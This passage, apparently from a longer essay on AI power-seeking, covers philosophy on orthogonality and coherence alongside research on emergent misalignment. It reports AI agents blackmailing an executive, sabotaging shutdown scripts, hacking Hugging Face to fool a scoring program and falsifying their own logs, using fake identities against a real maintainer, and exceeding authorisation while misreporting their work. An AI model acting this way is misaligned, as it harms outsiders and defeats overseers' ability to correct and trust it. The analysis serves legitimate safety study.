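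Later experiments produced a stronger effect and suggested how it works. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, even from small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside an affected model that is also strong when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it improved its behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good answers was enough to reverse the misalignment.

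This suggests that the model had learned many kinds of character from human writing, including villains, and that the insecure code pushed it towards playing one. People disagree about how worrying that is. A sceptic can say that a model which names Nazis as ideal dinner guests is imitating a film villain, and that its answers to eight provocative questions are weak evidence of what it would do with real power. The rates also vary widely, and when Craig Dickson (2025) repeated the experiment on nine newer open models, he got misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time.

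Even Yudkowsky thought the result might be good news. If training a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, then honesty, kindness and careful work may be connected inside it, and training that strengthens one could strengthen the others. But the same connection means that a developer who accidentally rewarded one kind of dishonesty could get a model that was worse in many other ways.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found signs of this under more realistic conditions. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. As it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and more willing to help people with harmful aims. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. As in the experiment with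 the security class, the effect depended on whether the act looked like a betrayal.

None of these experiments shows malice, which would require a model to want people to suffer and be willing to give something up to make it happen. The models' answers were inconsistent, and most were harmless. But an AI that controlled weapons or a prison could hurt people while playing a villain, even without a settled desire to hurt them. The experiments also show that such a character is easy to bring out, so an operator who wanted a cruel AI could create one deliberately.

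## Whether irrationality and confusion limit power

An operator who set out to make an AI cruel would have a strange idea of what is worth doing. This suggests a hopeful argument that anyone confused enough to want domination is too confused to achieve it. The argument would also apply to AI systems if those with senseless goals also planned badly.

Only some kinds of confusion could stop someone from taking power. Imagine a general who wants to rule his country. His preferences may be inconsistent, so that he would rather hold the port than the capital, the capital than the oil fields, and the oil fields than the port. He might then keep marching his army back and forth between them. He may also falsely believe that the navy will support him, or lose interest in the plot after a week. Any of these problems could ruin his coup. But he may instead be wrong about what is worth wanting, and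 give up a happy life for a palace where he is lonely and afraid. That mistake would not ruin the coup, because he would discover it only after he had won.

### Plato's tyrants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a young admirer of rhetoric called Polus claims that skilled speakers have great power because, like tyrants, they can have anyone killed, exiled or stripped of their property. Socrates answers that speakers and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities. They do what they think best, but almost nothing that they wish to do. Polus finds this monstrous, and Socrates leads him to it in steps (466–468):

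1. Power is good for the person who has it.
2. Doing whatever you think best, without understanding, is not good for you.
3. When people do one thing for the sake of another, they wish for the other thing. A patient takes medicine to be healthy and a merchant risks a voyage to be rich, but neither wishes for the medicine or the voyage.
4. What people ultimately wish for is something good, and killing or exiling someone is at best a means to it.
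5. So a tyrant who kills a man because he thinks it will benefit him, when it will really harm him, does what he thinks best but not what he wishes.
6. A tyrant who does not know what is good therefore lacks great power.

The first premise is the weak point, because power in Tarsney's sense need not benefit its holder. A man with a car has the power to drive it into a river. If a tyrant exiles a rival and is miserable afterwards, the rival is still in exile, so by Bales's test the tyrant had power over him.

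A little later, Plato has Socrates imagine walking into a crowded market with a dagger under his arm and boasting that he can kill anyone he likes. Socrates means to show that such power is worth little, and Polus objects that he would be punished. But the people in the market would be right to run, and a tyrant with a loyal army need not fear punishment.

The argument therefore implies a limit on how much a tyrant benefits from power, but not on his control over other people. His mistake could even make things worse for them, because a ruler who kills his enemies to feel safe, and still feels unsafe, may go on to kill his friends. Plato's reasoning protects people only if it persuades the would-be tyrant in time. That would happen reliably only if the cleverness needed to seize a city always came with the wisdom not to want it.

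### Whether a clever agent would question its goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

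Bostrom supported this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about pain as everyone does, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, although he minds the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom's argument is compatible with that view, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He might book all his dental work for Tuesdays and decline the anaesthetic to save money. Someone who wants to rule the world for no good reason might plan just as well.

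Bostrom added that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, because a system might be very good at planning and still lack what it needs to understand those facts.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two different kinds of intelligence. A program that only plays Go can beat every human without threatening anyone, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They argue that an AI able to reason beyond the game in this way could also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding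 which battles are worth fighting. In their view, an AI able to take over would have to think like the general, so it could also question its own goal. They accept that an AI limited to the foot soldier's kind of thinking might still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021) grants in his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goal, but he doubts that the AI would change it. An agent needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is its current goal. An AI that wants paperclips will therefore usually keep its goal, for the same reason as Bostrom's machine that counts sand. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI promises the first AI a mountain of paperclips if it adopts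 the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first AI refuses.

He also explains why greater intelligence might make a moral claim harder to accept. A clever agent is less likely than a stupid one to believe a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the Go player uses "better" to mean "wins more games of Go", then from its point of view it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins.

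Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon's objection works only if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical but does not rule this out. Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent AI might replace us with something that feels more of it.

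Müller and Cannon don't need all three claims. People revise their goals, whatever the truth about morality, and a system trained on human writing might do the same. But the hopeful argument works only if the agent reconsiders before it takes control and ends up wanting less control than it did. Reflection can also make people more willing to use force. Robespierre thought hard about the death penalty and went from opposing it to defending the Terror.

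The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer likelihood from possibility and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI. That is a fair criticism of risk estimates, but it gives little support to the hopeful argument, which holds only if a capable agent with a pointless goal is close to impossible.

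### Preferences that go round in circles

An agent with inconsistent preferences seems easier to defeat, because others can exploit it. Suppose a collector owns painting C, and she prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer offers her B in exchange for C and £1, and she accepts because she prefers B. For the same reason, she then accepts A for B and £1, and finally C for A and £1. She now has the painting she started with and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

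Some writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that highly capable agents will maximise expected utility. They reason that agents that fail to do so expose themselves to sure losses, and that training or competition will weed out agents that suffer such losses. This matters because theorems about power-seeking, such as Tarsney's, assume agents that maximise expected utility, though Tarsney himself is sceptical of this argument for the assumption.

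Elliott Thornley (2023) challenges the defence in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that the theorems people usually cite show that agents whose preferences obey certain rules maximise expected utility, but not that agents who break the rules must lose anything. One of those rules requires an agent to be able to rank any two options. Suppose a traveller would rather have a week in Rome with a £50 voucher than a week in Rome without one, but can't rank either against a week in Norway. She might swap Rome with the voucher for Norway, then Norway for Rome without the voucher, and end up worse off. If she never takes an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, nobody can exploit her in this way, even though she still can't rank Rome against Norway.

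In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales also concluded that this argument fails. One problem is that an agent only has to avoid the losses it will actually face, so a preference that a dealer could exploit does no harm if no such dealer turns up. Even the collector could notice after one round that she was paying for nothing.

This weakens the prediction that any capable AI will behave like the agents in the theorems. It also weakens the hopeful argument, because an agent can be inconsistent and still be hard to beat. A money pump works only if someone is free to propose the trades, and a ruler can have that person arrested. A dictator who changes his mind three times about where to build his new capital wastes the labour of thousands of people, but he can still keep control of them.

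Researchers disagree about how consistent language models are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models produced fewer preference cycles like the collector's, and a single scale of values described their choices better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted such scales to seven newer models. The scales predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing, though the paper argues that such preferences can fail to work as incentives.

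*Incoherent Values?* (2026) replies that fitting a scale to a fixed list of options is too easy a test of coherence. When the researchers varied the details of the options, the models looked less coherent, and letting a model reason before it answered mattered more than its size. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the models it studied rarely made circular choices, but that economically irrelevant features could affect their choices.

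Models show larger inconsistencies when they are asked for amounts of money. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, she should be willing to pay $50 to swap the worse for the better. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for estimates like these about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies in all three. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, though, so the result is only indirect evidence about any preferences of their own. A system that made such errors could also still carry out a plan.

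### Whether capable systems fail steadily or at random

Poor follow-through should be a better protection, since a takeover can succeed only if the agent sticks to a plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether an AI that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or is a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

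They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. Suppose an AI is meant to put 50 litres in a tank, and in four attempts it puts in 53, 57, 53 and 57. The average is 55, so the squared bias is 25, and the variance is 4. If the four attempts are 45, 55, 45 and 55, the average is right and all the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 4/29, or about 14 per cent, in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

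Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Since most of these tasks didn't produce numbers that could be averaged, they adapted the measure to work with answer choices and with the tests a program passes. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error was variance. The researchers call this their most robust finding. They also found it when comparing long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

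The results for larger models were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors remained just as inconsistent or became slightly more so. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the models' size reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

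A critic writing as RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the paper's measure of incoherence is only the proportion of error that comes from variance. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems.

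The finding about long reasoning may have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the scatter comes from the questions and reveals little about the models. The experiments tested models from the summer of 2025 on tasks with a known right answer, so they could not detect a hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that if developers train for the wrong objective, bias will dominate as systems become more capable.

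Random errors matter in long plans. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a 100-step plan at each step, it will complete the plan only about 37 per cent of the time. If a second system catches nine out of ten errors before they do any damage, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to the same question also reduced variance, although this isn't possible for an action that can't be undone. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to find other ways to keep their systems on task. An AI's unreliability may therefore protect people for a while, but developers are trying to reduce it.

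### What a dictator cannot find out

False beliefs have ruined many human rulers, and dictators are especially prone to them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained why in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, so he can't distinguish loyal subjects from frightened ones who pretend to be loyal. If he responds with more repression, people will hide their views even more. He can buy the support of his most important supporters, but he still can't be sure what they think.

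In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran, also an economist, studied what happens when a whole population hides what it really thinks. Suppose one citizen in a group of ten will protest alone. Two more will join once two people are protesting, and the others will join at three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. Only the first citizen protests. But if one of the two who were waiting for two protesters becomes slightly angrier and needs only one, she joins, which brings in the next person, and so on until all ten are protesting. People's opinions have barely changed, and the ruler had no way to see the protest coming. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. In December of that year, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally to show that he had public support, and the crowd began to jeer. He fled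 the next day, and a firing squad shot him three days later.

Mao Zedong made a far worse mistake and kept his power. In 1958, he pushed China's peasants into huge communes and demanded impossible increases in grain and steel. Local officials were afraid to report failure, so they exaggerated their harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for that year, but later official figures put the harvest at about 200 million. The state took its share based on the inflated reports, and villagers starved. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. In 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao. Mao had him dismissed, everyone else learned to keep quiet, and the famine got worse.

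Historians disagree about how much Mao knew and when. Other leaders took over much of economic policy, and in 1962 he criticised himself in front of some 7,000 officials. But he still led the party, and Peng's successor kept the army loyal to him. In 1966, he launched the Cultural Revolution, which purged many of the leaders who had managed the recovery from the famine. He was still in charge when he died ten years later.

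Mao's errors killed people who had no way to remove him. A firm that misjudged its harvest so badly would have gone bankrupt, and an elected government would probably have lost office. Mao stayed in power by being better than his rivals at party politics, which didn't require him to be right about grain.

### Borrowed competence

An attempt to take control is a contest, so a plotter's skill matters only relative to his opponents'. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total skill. A plotter with a skill of 20 whose opponents have a skill of 10 will win two times in three. If confusion reduces his skill to 5, his chance falls to one in three. But if his opponents are just as confused, so that their skill falls to 2.5, his chance returns to two in three.

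Suppose the confused plotter has an AI that adds 95 to his skill. His chance of beating opponents with a skill of 10 and no AI rises to 91 per cent. A clear-headed plotter with the same AI would have a 92 per cent chance, so his confusion makes almost no difference. If his opponents have an equally good AI, his chance drops to 49 per cent, which is why it matters so much whether they have one. These numbers are invented, and they assume that he doesn't interfere with the AI's work.

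An AI could make up for some of his failings better than others. If it read everyone's messages, it could tell him that the navy is hostile, which frightened courtiers might not admit. It could carry on with the plot when he got bored. If he preferred the port to the capital, the capital to the oil fields, and the oil fields to the port, it could choose an order and keep to it. Without the AI's help, these faults might have made his plot fail and saved his country. An obedient AI would do nothing about his mistaken belief that ruling will make him happy, because he has not asked it to. In Müller and Cannon's terms, it could be an excellent foot soldier for a general who never questions his own orders.

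A ruler with a capable AI adviser would still have to listen to it. Mao had capable ministers, and he dismissed the one who told him the truth. A ruler can similarly order an AI to agree with him, or keep replacing it until he finds one that does. An AI may also flatter him without being told to. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and traced this partly to training on human judgements that sometimes favoured flattering answers over correct ones. An AI with this fault would give a dictator the same problem as flattering ministers, though developers have reason to correct it because it also makes AI systems worse at ordinary work.

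A confused operator who relies on the AI is also vulnerable to it, because he can't easily check advice he doesn't understand. A misaligned system could therefore steer him more easily than it could a competent ruler. He might end up as a figurehead, and his subjects would be little better off.

### Overconfidence and the unilateralist's curse

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI considering a takeover judges its chances fairly well, but many human plotters don't. Overconfidence makes each attempt more likely to fail, which seems to support the hopeful argument that irrationality limits power, but it also leads more people to try.

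Suppose 100 people are in a position to seize power, and their real chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. As in the original threshold example, each will try if they think their chance is above 67 per cent.

| | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge their chances correctly | 33 | 84% | 28 |
| They overestimate by 20 percentage points | 53 | 74% | 39 |

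The overconfident group fails more often but still produces more takeovers. If overconfidence also made people careless and cut each person's real chance of success by about 30 per cent, the number of takeovers would fall back to roughly 28. There would then be about 26 failed attempts instead of five or six, and failed coups can also kill people or start civil wars. This example assumes that people's chances of success are spread evenly. If nearly everyone had very poor odds, overconfidence would mostly add failures.

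The problem can arise even when everyone has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a version that occurs when several people can each do something alone, and each judges separately whether it would be a good idea. The most enthusiastic person then decides for the whole group, and that person is often the one who has made the largest mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and a single player who thinks it would be more fun to tell him can spoil the surprise for everyone.

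Suppose ten well-meaning people could each take control of a country. It would be bad if any of them did, with a value of −10, but they can only estimate this value, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each has a 16 per cent chance of concluding that the country would be better off under them, and the chance that at least one of them does is 82 per cent. In the earlier calculation about ten people, the danger came from whoever was most willing to try. Here all ten would refrain if they knew the true value, and anyone who acts must have overestimated it by at least 10 points.

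Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if a majority would. If the ten people followed this majority rule and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken takeover would fall from 82 per cent to about one in 500. The rule would help much less if they all relied on the same AI adviser, because their errors would no longer be independent.

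The rule also restrains only people who want to do good and accept that they may be wrong. Someone planning a coup can hardly ask nine rivals to vote on it, but he can notice that they have had the same opportunity and not taken it, and count that as evidence against his own judgement.

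## What AI systems have done when control was within reach

Researchers can learn about AI systems by watching what they do when they could gain access or influence that nobody has given them. Since 2025, researchers have staged such opportunities in tests, and in July 2026 some systems found real ones.

These systems could gain control over one person's decision, the program meant to switch them off, or another organisation's computers, but none could have taken over a country. A system might want such control only to finish its task, or it might want to keep that control afterwards. It might also be playing a role that the situation suggests, or wrongly believe that it has permission. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the system knew about its limits and what it wanted the access for.

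### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 language models in a fictional company. Each model handled the company's email and could work out from it that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. In the main version of the test, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions.

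Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models. In a more extreme version, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Fortune (2025) reports that most models were willing to do this, and that Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none, according to a legal commentary from LawAI.

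Blackmail is an attempt to gain power over someone by Bales's test, but the models demanded only one decision from the executive. The scenario ended there, so it can't show whether a model would have made more demands if the executive had complied.

Survival could have been a means to the models' goals, as it is for Bostrom's sand-counting machine. Lynch and colleagues tested this by telling models that their replacement would pursue the same goals. The models then had no reason to resist for the sake of those goals, but the threat of replacement was still enough to lead models to blackmail.

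Training may have given the models some attachment to staying in operation, or they may have been playing a part, as the models retrained on insecure code seem to have done. An affair, a deadline and a single way out are familiar from thrillers, and a model trained on thousands of them may just continue the plot. LawAI argues that the models' behaviour is best understood through the threat and the incentives it created, without claiming that they had "true" intentions. That is reasonable for a court that has to classify an act, but it leaves open whether the same model would act this way in a less theatrical setting.

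There is some evidence that the models were not just playing a role. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in less than 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if it had thought of blackmail as a harmless move in a story. However, a model's choice may not depend on what it writes about its situation.

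The same result makes good behaviour in later tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the safety report released with the model, found very little misbehaviour of this kind. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and in some tests it behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion.

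### Systems that would not stop working

A simpler test is whether a system will let someone switch it off. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The models could interfere with the shutdown program and carry on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs, as Palisade reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025).

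Palisade then added an instruction telling the models to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that o3 still interfered in 7 runs out of 100, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models all complied once they had the instruction.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) extended the experiment to 13 models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Asking them in the user's message to allow it reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

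Models were less likely to obey an instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the standing rules a developer or business gives a model before any user writes to it. This is awkward for operators, because they would normally put a rule about shutdown there. Some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives several reasons not to infer much from these figures. The experiment used a single task in which no one could be harmed, and most of the resistance that remained after the instruction came from one of the 13 models. He also cites a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, in which the resistance disappeared when three leading models were told that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the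 researchers told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install something more capable.

The second result is hard to explain by a desire to survive, because a system that wanted to keep existing should have resisted more once it knew it was about to be erased. More probably, the models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to accept shutdown, and they misjudged which mattered more. A reader who commented on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that they might lean towards finishing because developers train such models on tasks that a program marks, and the models may behave as though a hidden program were still going to grade them.

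On either explanation, the motive is neither survival nor control. But the off-switch is still disabled, even if the system only did it to please an imaginary examiner. Thorstad's point about the single model is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the other models' compliance doesn't make up for one that resists. His point about harm is stronger. A model that resists shutdown to finish a list of maths problems might well accept shutdown if its work were killing people, and these experiments don't show whether it would.

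### Seven hundred agents and a scoring program

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, where each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 then took part in the attack.

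These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

Many of the agents had a task that nobody could have completed. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. So they set out to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find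 clues at Hugging Face.

METR understands that OpenAI was not using such a check. If that is right, the agents could have received full marks two days before the attack, and the problem they were trying to solve when they broke into another company's computers did not exist.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

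| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 per cent of the agents, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scoring. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, but nothing in the table resembles a wish to rule, or to keep Hugging Face's computers for their own sake. Omohundro would have predicted the behaviour in the third row, where agents that only had to pass a test collected other people's login details, computing power and internet access because these might be useful. This is better evidence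 for instrumental convergence than OpenAI's game of hide and seek, because the ExploitGym agents had been told to use only one method, whereas nobody had told the hide-and-seek players to leave the ramps alone.

The incident also doesn't look like a struggle for survival. Several agents risked their chance of success, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn something about the scoring. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated, but the others persuaded it. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Their behavior also fits Bostrom's remark that a program with many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them.

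Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. So few held back partly because about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect far more of 533 people to refuse the same invitation, or at least to tell somebody.

METR found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents noted that it was not. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents set themselves limits. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another kept using stolen login details but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could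 email a real researcher to ask for data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so any chance of success was worth taking unless the agent had a strong enough aversion to cheating. Developers could easily give such an agent more reason to be honest by crediting it for correctly reporting that the task can't be done.

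The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contain small, successful tests of this. They were mostly trying to deceive the scoring program, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from people. METR warns, however, that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

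METR's account also ends on 13 July. Many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, had stopped running a day earlier for reasons METR could not establish, so nobody saw what they would have done if they had found what they were looking for. OpenAI reports that agents broke further into its systems in the following days, but METR did not investigate those break-ins. There is good evidence that the agents wanted access only as a means during the days the account covers, but it doesn't show that they would ever have given the access up.

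### False identities in a British test

A smaller case from the same month involved more deliberate deception of people. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

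Most of the 19 were part of a single Mythos agent's sustained effort, so the count is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. That agent tried to get harmful code into a real piece of public software. It researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

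According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. It could more easily have misjudged what it was allowed to do than the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the limits of the task. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

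The agent may also have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though AISI calls the evidence on this mixed. An agent whose job is to act as a hacker inside a simulated network has some reason to assume that a stranger on the internet is simulated too. Inventing identities and covering its tracks would then be appropriate ways to do its job. But it would have behaved the same way if it had known the maintainer was real and not cared.

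None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. This is weak evidence that they did not want lasting control, since those systems would have been an obvious place to start.

AISI later ran tests that left less room for misunderstanding. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation of the whole outside world, so that no real person could be affected. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. In some tests, Astra continued even though its instructions prohibited anything not on a list.

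Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside its limits and then took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Carlsmith had worried about this kind of loophole in a rule that leaves an AI to judge what people would object to. Astra may have suspected that it was in a simulation, where the action would indeed be harmless. But it had still disobeyed, and an AI that obeys only when it thinks the consequences are real would also disobey in a real situation that it mistook for a simulation.

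### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version was worse in some of these respects. On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave users less accurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. None of these reports gives a rate, so we can't tell how large the decline was.

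The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up before a task is complete, and this improvement may explain the rest of its behavior. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that it would press on without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. An assistant is not much use if it stops to ask about every obstacle, but if its training rewards it for getting past obstacles, it may come to treat rules as obstacles too.

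Astra suggests that when developers train AI systems to follow through better, the systems can also become less restrained. Poor follow-through may therefore be an unreliable safeguard against AI systems gaining control. The link between persistence and overreach is still only a plausible guess, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

Nothing in these reports indicates that GPT-6.1 Astra wanted power. Employees also commonly exceed their authority to finish a job, and few of them do it to gain control of the company. An incident on 20 September, which involved a different OpenAI model, doesn't indicate a desire for power either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours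 later. The agent was presumably looking for help with its work.

### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

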